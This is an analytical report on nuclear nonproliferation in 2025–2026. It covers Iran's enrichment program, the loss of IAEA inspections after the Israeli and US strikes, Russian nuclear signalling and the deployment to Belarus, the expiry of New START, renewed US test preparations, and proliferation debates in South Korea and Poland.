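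Iran has tried hiding and then hedging. The IAEA and Western governments say it had an organised weapons programme until 2003, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). Iran has always denied this. In 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed that the government was building an enrichment plant at Natanz without telling inspectors, and in 2009 Western leaders exposed another at Fordow. After that, most of what outsiders could see looked like hedging. Iran enriched uranium in declared plants, inspectors measured it, and officials insisted they did not want a bomb.

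By 2025 Iran was hedging and enriching some of its uranium to 60%, a short step from the roughly 90% used in weapons. According to the IAEA, no other non-nuclear state in the NPT has built up a stock of uranium enriched to that level. The reactor at Iran's Bushehr power station uses uranium enriched to 4.5%. Narang's categories describe what a government does, but outsiders have to guess what it intends, because it may run the same enrichment plant for years whether or not it has decided to build a weapon.

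### The 2015 deal and its collapse

In July 2015 Iran agreed to the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. Iran gave up most of its enriched uranium and accepted limits on enrichment, many of them lasting 10 or 15 years, and the other governments lifted nuclear sanctions. Iran also applied the Additional Protocol and let inspectors monitor the workshops that made centrifuge parts. American officials estimated that if Iran broke the deal, it would need about a year to produce enough material for one weapon, up from two or three months before the agreement.

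Under the deal, Iran could still hedge, but it was further from a weapon and more closely observed. Critics complained that the main limits would expire and that Iran would keep its enrichment industry. Supporters thought a year's warning was worth having, and that no other policy had given inspectors so much access.

President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and restored sanctions, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits. Iran began exceeding those limits in 2019. In February 2021 it stopped applying the Additional Protocol and shut inspectors out of the centrifuge workshops, and that April it began enriching uranium to 60%.

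Iran also stopped following a rule, modified Code 3.1, under which a government must tell the IAEA about a new nuclear facility as soon as it decides to build one. Under the older rule, a government could normally wait until 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive. The IAEA says Iran cannot abandon the newer rule on its own.

### Two wars and an interim memorandum

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement. The finding concerned uranium traces at undeclared sites, which the agency had spent years investigating (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, Reuters). On the same day Iran told the agency about a new enrichment plant, its fourth, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing that day.

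| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 13–24 June 2025 | Israel attacked Iran, including nuclear sites, and the United States bombed three of these sites on 22 June |
| End of June 2025 | The IAEA decided to withdraw all its inspectors for their safety |
| 2 July 2025 | Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation with the agency |
| 9 September 2025 | Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspections |
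| 28 September 2025 | UN resolutions ordering Iran to stop enriching came back into force, though Iran calls this void |
| 20 November 2025 | Iran ended the Cairo agreement |
| 28 February 2026 | The United States and Israel attacked again, and inspections stopped |
| 8 April 2026 | A ceasefire began |
| 18 June 2026 | Iran and the United States signed an interim memorandum |
| 17 August 2026 | The deadline for a final agreement passed without one |
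| 9 September 2026 | The IAEA's board reported Iran to the UN Security Council |
| 13 November 2026 | The agency told its members that it still could not verify Iran's enriched uranium |

The dates of the ceasefire, the memorandum and the deadline come from Xinhua's *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026).

*West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the strikes of June 2025 destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. The attacks of February 2026 killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, who had long said publicly that Islam forbids nuclear weapons. Outsiders do not know whether his successors feel bound by that.

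The fighting in 2026 also came close to working reactors. Satellite images showed damage to a structure about 350 metres from the reactor at Bushehr. On 17 May a drone damaged an electrical installation at the Barakah nuclear plant in the United Arab Emirates, and the plant then needed backup diesel power, according to Director General Rafael Grossi's statement to the agency's board (IAEA, 2026).

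The June memorandum seemed to settle the question of access for only a few days. Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) described its 14 points as broad agreements in principle to end the war. According to Euronews' *IAEA chief says inspections of Iran's nuclear sites 'going to happen'* (2026), Grossi took the memorandum to mean that inspections of the bombed enrichment sites were "going to happen", but Tehran denied having agreed to any.

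No inspections of those sites followed. In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Iran's ambassador to the agency, Najafi (2026), accused the United States of breaking the memorandum after three weeks by resuming its attacks and naval blockade. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported only that tensions continued to rise. In early December an Iranian naval commander said the Strait of Hormuz was still closed and promised to break the blockade.

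### What the inspectors no longer know

The IAEA aims to detect the diversion of a bomb's worth of highly enriched uranium within a month, so inspectors should check such material about once a month. They have not been able to verify Iran's highly enriched uranium since the bombing began in June 2025. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), the longer this gap lasts, the greater the risk that the agency cannot give assurance that the material is still in peaceful use.

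The agency's last estimate of Iran's stockpile is for 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. It estimates that Iran then had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched up to 60%, though news reports often present this as the amount Iran has now. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms, and the agency calculated the rest from Iran's declarations and the plants' past operating records. In June 2026 the agency wrote that it could give no information about the stockpile's current size, composition or whereabouts.

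Murphy reports that the amount is "enough, if enriched further, for 10 nuclear weapons" by the IAEA's measure. Grossi also used the figure of ten in a 2025 Associated Press interview, and added that it did not mean Iran had a weapon. The measure covers only material. Iran would still have to enrich the uranium further and then complete the work of making a weapon.

Inspectors have not been inside the workshops where Iran makes and assembles centrifuges since February 2021, long before the air strikes, so the agency does not know how many Iran has. This makes the missing uranium more worrying, because Iran could have centrifuges that were never in the plants that Israel and the United States bombed.

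The new plant at Isfahan is a third gap. According to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), diplomats believe it is in a tunnel network there, but the agency says it does not know the exact location or whether the plant contains nuclear material. Iran has said only that the site came under attack. The plant may be wrecked, or it may never have held any centrifuges.

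More specific claims about the uranium today are inferences. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* says that Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60% probably survived the 2025 strikes, and the IAEA believes that more than 200 kilograms is still at one site. In February 2026 the agency told Iran that satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic near tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, and asked to inspect the tunnels. Iran replied that normal inspections were "untenable". Even with software that sorts satellite images quickly, the images can show vehicles coming and going but not what they carry.

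Readmitting inspectors would not immediately restore the record. The agency has asked Iran for a special report on its enriched uranium and for updated information about the damaged plants, and inspectors would then check both on site. If they found less uranium than the June 2025 estimate, the rest might be under rubble, the bombing might have dispersed it, or Iran might have moved it elsewhere. Inspectors might never be able to rule out that Iran had moved it. In that case, as in Iraq before 1991, they could check whether the declaration was accurate but not whether it was complete.

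The loss already affects the agency's formal findings. A board resolution published by the IAEA (2026) in June notes that the agency could not draw a conclusion for 2025 about nuclear material that Iran had previously declared. The finding is not an accusation that Iran diverted the uranium, for which the agency has no proof, but the agency cannot rule that out.

### Access under the threat of attack

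The United States, Britain, France and Germany argue that Iran must admit inspectors whatever the state of the war. In March 2026 the three European governments said in the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and UNSC resolutions in Iran* (2026) that they had not taken part in the strikes, but they have joined Washington in demanding access. In the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), the four governments acknowledged in September that safety concerns had affected inspections, but said that no technical or nuclear safety reason now prevented them. Grossi told the Security Council in October that access was "Iran's legal obligation", according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

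The four governments also say in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) that the board's finding of June 2025 obliged it to report Iran to the Security Council, but that it put this off at several meetings to give Iran more time. The board voted to refer Iran in September 2026, with 23 members in favour, eight abstaining, and Russia, China and Niger against. Russia and China have vetoes in the Security Council, so the referral is unlikely to lead to action against Iran.

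Iran answers that nobody can inspect a site that may be bombed again. Najafi pointed out that the agency itself had stopped inspections in June 2025 and withdrawn its staff for their safety. He cited the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, arguing that a state may suspend a duty when unforeseen events make it impossible to perform. He blamed the countries that attacked Iran for the loss of continuity of knowledge.

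In November Iran told the agency that discussions about monitoring could not go ahead under "persistent, explicit, and public threats" from the American president, the Associated Press reported. Iran promised to resume full safeguards when conditions allowed. It also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme, and stressed that the agency must keep what it learns confidential.

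Grossi said in a statement (IAEA, 2025) that the attacks had led to an "inevitable suspension" of inspections. The 2026 war began two days after American and Iranian negotiators had held indirect talks in Geneva, with technical discussions planned for the following week. Iran's government therefore has reason to fear that anything it tells inspectors about its uranium will help an attacker find targets.

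But danger does not explain everything Iran did. Najafi said that Iran had never suspended its safeguards obligations, although its president had signed a law suspending cooperation. Between August 2025 and February 2026, Iran let inspectors into undamaged sites, eventually including every one that contained nuclear material. (The Associated Press writes that they have inspected only Bushehr since June 2025, but the IAEA's report lists these other visits.) During the same months, Iran gave the agency no access to the bombed sites and no written account of the uranium that had been in them, although a written account would not have put any inspector at risk.

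Iran may be withholding this information because it fears another attack, because it wants to keep the option of building a weapon, or both. Either motive would lead it to withhold the same information.

Najafi also argued that the agency has never reported the diversion of "even 'one gram'" of Iranian material, and that its board closed the file on Iran's past work in 2015. But the agency concluded in its final assessment that year that Iran had carried out a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003. The more recent dispute is about undeclared material and sites that Iran has still not explained.

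### What the bombing achieved

One argument for force is that a campaign of less than two weeks put Iran's known operating enrichment plants out of action, after the country had spent decades building up its capacity to make fissile material. According to the Arms Control Association, Iranian officials say the damage has stopped the country from enriching uranium. If that is true, Iran cannot turn its 60% uranium into weapons-grade material until it repairs or replaces what it lost. Sanctions and inspections had not stopped enrichment, and the stock of 60% uranium had grown while both were in place.

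Other governments may also have taken the strikes as a warning. Iran openly developed the ability to build a nuclear weapon, and its enemies attacked without waiting for it to build one. A country considering the same approach now has to weigh the risk of spending billions on an enrichment plant and losing it overnight to air strikes. Outsiders may never know whether any government has drawn this lesson.

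Earlier raids had mixed results. In 2007 Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria was building in secret, and Syria never rebuilt it. Israel also bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, near Baghdad, in 1981. A 2011 article by Braut-Hegghammer, based on Iraqi sources, found that the Osirak raid forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but also set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before.

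Iran now has more in common with Iraq after the 1981 strike than with Syria after the 2007 strike. Syria had one reactor, built with North Korean help, and was in a civil war within four years. Iran makes its own centrifuges and has trained nuclear engineers for decades. In early December its nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that this expertise would allow it to rebuild the damaged installations, according to PressTV's *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks* (2026). PressTV is a state broadcaster and Eslami has an interest in sounding confident, but Iran has already built these plants once under sanctions.

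The bombing has also made it harder to tell whether Iran is rebuilding. Before June 2025, inspectors regularly visited the enrichment plants and measured what they produced. Governments now depend on satellites, spies and intercepted messages, and intelligence services have misjudged secret programmes before. Air strikes also require good intelligence, because an air force can hit only the plants it knows about.

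The damage may extend beyond Iran. Some governments may be less forthcoming with inspectors after watching Israel and the United States bomb facilities that Iran had declared. During the 2025 war, Grossi warned in the *IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors* that the conflict "risks collapsing the global nuclear non-proliferation regime". China's ambassador, Li (2025), blamed the attacks for a "major reversal" in the Iranian nuclear issue in *Statement by H.E. Ambassador Li Song under the agenda item 6(f)*. China is a rival of the United States and can be expected to blame the attacks, but Grossi has less reason to take Iran's side.

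The effect on Iran's intentions is harder to judge. Its leaders could reason that hedging provoked two wars and gave them no weapon to deter either. North Korea left the NPT, tested a bomb, and has not suffered a similar attack. But Iran's enemies have shown that they have good intelligence and are willing to strike, so a secret attempt to build a weapon could bring another war before it succeeded. There is no public evidence that Iran has decided to build one.

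On balance, the strikes have probably made it harder for Iran to produce a weapon soon, because the loss of the plants is well documented and a secret replacement is only a possibility. This advantage will shrink as Iran repairs the damage, and the uncertainty about its uranium will grow for as long as inspectors stay away. Only inspectors could confirm that Iran had not restarted the programme. Without them, the United States and Israel would have to keep watching from outside and be ready to bomb again, with no reliable way of knowing whether they had found everything.

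### The price of readmitting inspectors

Iran sent mixed signals about talks in early December 2026. On 5 December the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, called the June memorandum an "available basis" for negotiations and said that the two sides' demands partly overlapped. In an interview reported the next day, he said that Iran was ready for either war or diplomacy, according to Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026). He added that Washington would have to meet seven Iranian demands or take other steps to build confidence if it wanted to earn Iran's trust. PressTV then reported that the supreme leader had not authorised talks and that the IAEA had no inspectors in Iran.

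The agency has suggested "technical and gradual measures" to bring its inspectors back. Iran could, for example, report on its uranium before opening the damaged sites. Even a partial report would give inspectors something to check, although it might also reveal the uranium's location to Iran's enemies.

Araghchi says that Iran wants a permanent end to the war and conditions that would prevent further attacks. In 1994 Ukraine received assurances of that kind, which Russia broke. Libya asked for a security guarantee in 2003 and did not get one. Iran would have to believe a promise from the United States, which has attacked it in two successive years, both times while the two countries were negotiating. The promise would also have to cover attacks by Israel, which did not sign the June memorandum.

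## Russia's war in Ukraine and the end of arms limits

Russia has threatened to use nuclear weapons many times since it invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, but has not used one. No other nuclear power has fought such a long war in Europe, so the war is an unusually hard test of whether states will refrain from using nuclear weapons. Meanwhile, the agreements that limited the largest arsenals have lapsed. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that Russia has about 4,400 warheads, slightly more than a year earlier. They add that Russia's short-range arsenal has not grown by the large amount the Pentagon predicted five years ago.

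### Nuclear signals since 2022

| Date | Russian signal | What outsiders saw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2022 | President Vladimir Putin warned against interference and put nuclear forces on a "special" alert | American officials reported no change in those forces |
| September 2022 | Putin promised to defend Russian territory by all available means | The most serious scare of the war |
| March–June 2023 | Putin announced that Russia would station weapons in Belarus, then said the first warheads had arrived | Construction, but disputed evidence of warheads |
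| May 2024 | Exercise with short-range nuclear forces | The Pentagon saw no change in strategic posture |
| November 2024 | New nuclear doctrine, then an Oreshnik missile fired at Dnipro | The missile carried an inert payload |
| October 2025 | Tests of a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo | No nuclear explosion |
| May 2026 | Three-day nuclear exercise with Belarus | Practice deliveries of warheads to Belarusian units |

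Russia openly linked some of these steps to Western policy. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Links Nonstrategic Nuclear Exercises to Threats* quotes a Pentagon spokesperson who called the announcement of the 2024 exercise "irresponsible rhetoric". The May 2026 exercise was far larger. Russia's defence ministry said it involved more than 65,000 troops and 13 submarines, according to *Nuclear force exercises in Russia and Belarus* (2026) by the Polish research institute OSW. Taranov and Sivitsky's *Russia and Belarus Held Major Nuclear Drill* reports that some Russian officials and experts openly urged the government during the exercise to consider nuclear strikes on Ukraine and NATO.

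The doctrine that Putin signed on 19 November 2024 widened the conditions for nuclear use. Under the 2020 version, Russia could answer a conventional attack with nuclear weapons if the attack threatened the state's existence. Now a "critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus is enough. Russia also treats an attack by a non-nuclear state as a joint attack if a nuclear state supports it, and Moscow describes the war with Ukraine in those terms.

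Ukraine has arguably met some of these conditions. It seized part of Russia's Kursk region in August 2024, fired American long-range missiles into Russia that November, and in June 2025 sent drones that destroyed or damaged strategic bombers at bases deep inside the country. Russia replied with conventional weapons each time. The doctrine permits Russia to use nuclear weapons under these conditions but does not require it to, so Putin can threaten to use them without committing himself.

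Russia's launch of an Oreshnik missile in 2024 was a signal that stopped well short of nuclear use. *Possible Oreshnik Deployment in Belarus* (Lewis, 2025) reports that this medium-range missile can carry up to six nuclear warheads, but the one that hit a factory in Dnipro carried inert metal projectiles. Russia gave the United States brief notice of the launch through a channel meant for reducing nuclear risks.

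No government has publicly confirmed that Russia prepared to use a nuclear weapon during the war. American officials repeatedly said they saw no sign of it, but one later told the journalist Jim Sciutto that the United States might not have noticed preparations to use a single small weapon.

### The autumn of 2022

In September 2022 Ukrainian troops broke through Russian lines in the north-east and pressed towards Kherson in the south. Putin called up reservists on 21 September and said of his promise to defend Russian territory, "This is not a bluff." Nine days later he declared that four Ukrainian regions, including land that Ukraine was retaking, were part of Russia.

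American officials feared that Putin would use a short-range nuclear weapon to stop a rout. David Sanger of The New York Times reported in 2024 that the CIA had put the chance at 50% or higher if Ukrainian forces destroyed Russia's defensive lines and looked able to retake Crimea. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, later said the probability might have risen from 5% to 15%. The two estimates are compatible, because the CIA's applies only if the lines collapsed. If the chance of a collapse had been one in five, for example, a 50% risk in that case would have added 10 percentage points to the overall risk.

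The alarm grew in late October, when Russia's defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, called his American, British, French and Turkish counterparts and accused Ukraine of planning to set off a dirty bomb. Western governments suspected that he was preparing a pretext. Ukraine invited the IAEA to inspect the three sites Russia had named, and the agency's inspectors found no sign of undeclared nuclear work.

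The United States warned Russia publicly and privately against using nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said in September that Washington had told the Kremlin at very high levels that nuclear use would have "catastrophic consequences", but he did not say publicly what they would be. In Ankara in November, the CIA's director, William Burns, repeated the warning in person to the head of Russia's foreign intelligence service.

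Russia's most important remaining partners also objected. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, told Putin in September that this was not an era of war. On 26 October India's defence minister told Shoigu that neither side should resort to nuclear weapons. China's leader, Xi Jinping, told the German chancellor on 4 November that the world should oppose the use of nuclear weapons and threats to use them.

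Putin said on 27 October that a nuclear strike on Ukraine would make no political or military sense. Two weeks later, Russian troops abandoned the city of Kherson, the only regional capital they had captured since the invasion. They left in fairly good order, so the collapse that had most worried the Americans did not happen.

### Explaining Russia's restraint

Deterrence is a plausible explanation, since Putin had received serious warnings before he played down the nuclear option. But Ukraine had no nuclear weapons, and no ally had promised to use them in its defence. American planners reportedly leaned towards a conventional response. If deterrence worked, it was because Putin feared a direct war with the United States that might later become nuclear, and could not be sure how such a war would begin.

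Nuclear weapons also had little military value in Ukraine. Ukrainian forces were spread along a front of many hundreds of kilometres, so one or two small weapons would have changed little, and more could have contaminated land that Russia claimed and harmed Russian troops. This explains why Russia did not use them on the battlefield, but it is a weaker explanation of why Putin did not explode one as a warning, perhaps over the sea, to frighten Kyiv into surrender.

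Burns said in December 2022 that the concerns Xi and Modi had raised had affected the Russians. Blinken believed that China had told Moscow not to use nuclear weapons. Both China and India had leverage because Western sanctions had made Russia much more dependent on trade with them. But American officials had been asking Beijing and Delhi to speak up, so they had an interest in saying that it had worked. Xi's public remark also came eight days after Putin changed his tone, so it cannot have caused the change, though a private message might have.

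The norm against nuclear use is harder to separate from the other explanations, because it may be part of the reason partners objected. A strong taboo should keep officials from even considering a nuclear strike. The New York Times reported in November 2022 that senior Russian commanders had discussed, without Putin, when and how they might use a short-range nuclear weapon. If that is correct, the taboo was weak among those commanders. Putin may still have expected serious political consequences for breaking it.

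Russian records could show much of why Russia has not used nuclear weapons in Ukraine. If staff officers dismissed nuclear strikes as useless before any American warning arrived, the weapons' low military value would explain more of Russia's restraint than deterrence does. Notes of Putin's private talks with Xi would show whether China seriously threatened to restrict trade or only expressed concern. If Putin's advisers worried mostly about Russia's reputation, that would be evidence that the norm against nuclear use mattered. Without such records, the best evidence would be another Russian defeat in which one of these pressures was missing, for example because China had stopped objecting.

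Putin may also have refrained from using nuclear weapons because he had little need for them. Russia has never come close to losing the war in a way that threatened his rule. The evidence gives good reason to believe that a nuclear power can accept a serious setback without using nuclear weapons, but much less reason to believe that a leader who expects to be overthrown would show the same restraint.

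### Russian warheads for Belarusian launchers

Belarus sent its last Soviet warheads to Russia in 1996. In a referendum three days after the invasion, it dropped its commitment to non-nuclear status from its constitution. In 2023 it signed an agreement with Russia on storing Russian short-range weapons in Belarus. Sergei Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, described the weapons in June 2026 as a counterweight to Ukraine and NATO, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026).

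It remains unclear whether any Russian warheads are in Belarus. Charter 97's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report says the US Defense Intelligence Agency had "no reason to doubt" Putin's claim as of July 2023. In May 2026 Kristensen and Korda found that a storage site in Belarus seemed to be nearing completion. The EurAsian Times (2026) reported that Russia's defence ministry said that month it had delivered warheads to field storage in Belarus, but the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *In The Latest Russia-Belarus Non-Strategic Nuclear Exercise, Putin and Lukashenka Show Teeth* (2026) describes these as mock deliveries. A senior NATO official told the Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal (2026) in June that the infrastructure was in place but the alliance saw no sign of warheads. Russia may have brought some in and removed them, or it may be keeping them nearby until a crisis.

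Russia says that its troops have custody of the nuclear warheads in Belarus and that only the Russian president can authorise their use. Belarus contributes missile launchers, aircraft and crews. This arrangement would give Belarus less control over the warheads than Ukraine had in the early 1990s, when Ukrainian troops guarded warheads they could not fire. Alexander Lukashenko, who has ruled Belarus since 1994, said in 2023 that he would not hesitate to order the use of the weapons if Belarus were attacked, but there is no public evidence that he could.

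The arrangement changes custody more in wartime than in peacetime. If Russian guards handed a warhead to a Belarusian missile crew, soldiers of a non-nuclear state would hold it, and Moscow would depend on its codes and the crew's obedience. Basing warheads in Belarus also puts them closer to the fighting, requires moving them across a border, and adds more people Russia has to trust. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, has said NATO should treat the Oreshnik missiles in Belarus as a legitimate target.

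Many analysts consider the deployment mainly political, since Russia can already reach the same targets from its own territory. The Foreign Policy Research Institute notes that earlier joint exercises seemed designed to teach Belarusian forces only basic nuclear procedures. Belarusian officials hinted at a striking nuclear display before the Zapad exercise in September 2025, but none appeared in public, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025). The Arms Control Association's *Belarus, Russia Practice Nuclear Operations* reports that Lukashenko still confirmed his forces had practised launching tactical nuclear weapons during the exercise.

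The deployment may also be reversible. Charter 97 (2026), a Belarusian opposition news site, reports that in a November 2026 interview with the French magazine Le Point, Lukashenko did not rule out removing Russia's nuclear-capable missiles if that would help bring peace.

### NATO's arrangements and the legal argument

Russia and Belarus say they are only copying NATO. The United States keeps an estimated 100 nuclear bombs in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. American personnel have custody of the bombs in peacetime, and the bombs have coded locks of the kind Kennedy ordered in 1962. In a war, allied pilots could drop some of them if the American president authorised it. The United Kingdom, which has its own nuclear submarines, announced in 2025 that it would join the scheme and buy aircraft that can carry American bombs. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) list nine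 countries, including Belarus, that operate nuclear forces in Europe, plus Turkey as a host.

Article I of the NPT forbids nuclear-weapon states to transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone. Article II forbids other members to receive them. The United States holds that stationing bombs on an ally's territory transfers neither the weapons nor control over them. American officials set out this position before the treaty came into force. They argued that a transfer would follow only a decision to go to war, when the treaty would no longer apply. Soviet negotiators knew of this interpretation and signed the treaty anyway.

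Many non-nuclear states reject NATO's argument that its nuclear sharing is legal because the United States keeps control of the bombs. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has no clause suspending it in wartime, and these states argue that training pilots to drop nuclear bombs is preparation for a forbidden transfer. Russia made the same complaint for years and called on the United States to withdraw its bombs from Europe. Russia now uses NATO's reasoning itself, saying that it has kept control of the weapons in Belarus. *Russian Nuclear Weapons in Belarus*, by the private intelligence firm Grey Dynamics, agrees that the deployment does not formally violate the treaty.

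If the American interpretation is valid, the Russian deployment is probably legal too, and neither side can easily condemn the other without undermining its own case. The schemes differ in practice, since NATO's predates the treaty and its members plan nuclear missions in a standing committee, while Russia set up its scheme during a war of conquest against the host's neighbour. The comparison with NATO also fits poorly with Moscow's explanations. The Jamestown Foundation points out that in 2024 Russia first presented its nuclear exercises as a response to Western threats, and that Russia and Belarus only later described them as routine imitation of NATO.

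### What ended in February 2026

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, was the last treaty limiting their long-range nuclear forces. It allowed each country up to 1,550 deployed warheads on up to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and up to 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia’s Nuclear Weapons*. The treaty did not cover warheads in storage or short-range weapons, such as those meant for Belarus.

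Verification was as valuable as the limits. Each country could make up to 18 short-notice inspections a year. The two also exchanged detailed data twice a year and told each other when missiles moved or changed status. Inspectors could count the warheads on a particular missile, which a satellite cannot do.

Verification under New START broke down long before the treaty's limits expired. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation in the treaty, citing American support for Ukraine, but said Russia would keep to the limits. For the treaty's last three years, each government relied mainly on its own intelligence to judge whether the other was complying.

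In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year after the treaty ended. President Donald Trump did not accept, and when it expired on 5 February 2026 he called for "a new, improved, and modernized Treaty". The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026) says American officials want the replacement to cover all Russian nuclear weapons and China's growing arsenal. China has insisted since 2020 that the United States and Russia should first cut their much larger forces.

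Neither Russia nor the United States is publicly known to have greatly expanded its nuclear forces since the limits expired. Six days after the expiry, Russian Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov said that Russia would hold its forces steady as long as the United States did. An American official said that Washington would expand only if the president ordered it. The press reported an informal understanding, but Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary of state for arms control, said, "I know of no such agreement." Both countries could put more warheads on existing missiles fairly quickly, and without inspections, each would have to guess how many the other had added.

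There are still no negotiations on a replacement. The Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) reported in August that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals. By late September the Kremlin was saying that talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). Washington has taken a smaller step with China. *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reports that the Trump administration is pressing for each country to let the other visit some of its nuclear sites.

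Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. In their declaration, published in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), they repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing proliferation. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said the text set no ambitious goals.

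The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls the declaration "useful but woefully insufficient" and points out that the three countries, with Britain and France, had made a stronger statement in January 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine seven weeks after that statement. Even so, the Shenzhen meeting is the first sign that all three leaders will discuss the subject together, which China had long resisted.

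### Preparing to test again

The United States last conducted a nuclear test explosion in 1992. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all such explosions, but it has never come into force because it still needs ratification by nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023.

In October 2025, shortly after Russia tested its nuclear-powered missile and torpedo, Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Tests* (2026) notes that his meaning was unclear because Russia had tested delivery systems without exploding a warhead. Yeaw said in February 2026 that the president was serious. *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests* (Tandon 2026) reported that the United States was ready to carry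 out small explosions to match the secret tests it accuses China and Russia of conducting. Both countries deny the accusation.

The most specific charge concerns an event near China's Lop Nur test site on 22 June 2020. The organisation that runs the treaty's monitoring network confirmed that it detected two very small tremors 12 seconds apart, but said it could not tell what caused them. The network can reliably identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were far smaller. The best way to settle the dispute would be to send inspectors to the site, but this would require the treaty to be in force, and the countries that have not ratified it, including the United States and China, are preventing that.

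The Arms Control Association's *Two Nuclear Wrongs Don’t Make a Right* reports that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) and US Strategic Command have both said there is no technical or military need for explosive tests. An internal planning document nevertheless commits the NNSA to carrying out the president's order before the end of 2028. Defense Daily's *Yeaw Ties Nuclear Testing Concerns To Arms Control, Modernization* reports that in August Yeaw defended the preparations at a conference in Omaha, arguing that testing and arms control reinforce each other. Russia's foreign ministry called the preparations a threat to the moratorium, according to the state news agency RIA Novosti (2026).

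One country's nuclear test could give others a justification to test. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty at divisive time* (Lederer, 2026) quotes a speech in which the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned of reciprocal tests and an arms race. *The CTBT at 30* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that the United States has carried out more than half of the world's roughly 2,000 nuclear tests. Countries with less test data, such as China, would probably learn more from new tests than the United States would.

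### Allies with doubts

Russia invaded Ukraine after giving it the Budapest assurances, and the United States has avoided fighting Russia, a nuclear power, on Ukraine's behalf. Governments that rely on American protection have noticed this, as well as Trump's statement that he might not defend allies who spend too little on their own armed forces.

In South Korea, public support for acquiring the country's own nuclear weapons was high even before the war. The Asan Institute in Seoul found 76% support in 2025, the highest in its surveys. Experts and officials are much more cautious. When the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington surveyed South Korea's strategic elite in 2024, only about a third were in favour. Polls also differ on how firm public support is. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs found in 2022 that support barely weakened when respondents considered the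 consequences, while the Korea Institute for National Unification found in 2023 that support fell well below half.

President Yoon Suk Yeol said in January 2023 that South Korea might build its own nuclear weapons if the threat from North Korea grew. That April he reaffirmed the country's commitment to the NPT in return for a larger role in discussing American nuclear plans. His successor, Lee Jae-myung, has instead pursued nuclear-powered submarines, an effort the United States agreed to support in 2025.

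Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, told parliament in March 2025 that the country should look at "opportunities related to nuclear weapons". He was referring mainly to a French offer to discuss protecting other European countries. Andrzej Duda, then Poland's president, asked the United States to station nuclear weapons on Polish soil. In a poll that year for the newspaper Rzeczpospolita, slightly more than half of respondents wanted Poland to have its own nuclear weapons.

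These statements and polls are good evidence that doubts about American protection have made it respectable to discuss acquiring nuclear weapons, but they do little to show that Poland or South Korea will build them. Poland's leaders have mostly asked for a share in an ally's nuclear deterrent, and Yoon's remark helped him get a stronger promise of protection from Washington.

Both countries would also face the supply-chain barrier. South Korea has a large nuclear power industry but no plant for enriching uranium or separating plutonium, and its cooperation agreement with the United States restricts both. Poland has a research reactor but no nuclear power station yet. Either country would have to leave the NPT openly or deceive inspectors, and would risk sanctions that could severely damage its export-dependent economy. In the 1970s the United States stopped a secret South Korean weapons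 programme by threatening to withdraw its support.

The most dangerous period would be the years between starting a programme and having a usable weapon. The country might lose American protection during that time, and North Korea or Russia would have a reason to attack before the weapon was ready.

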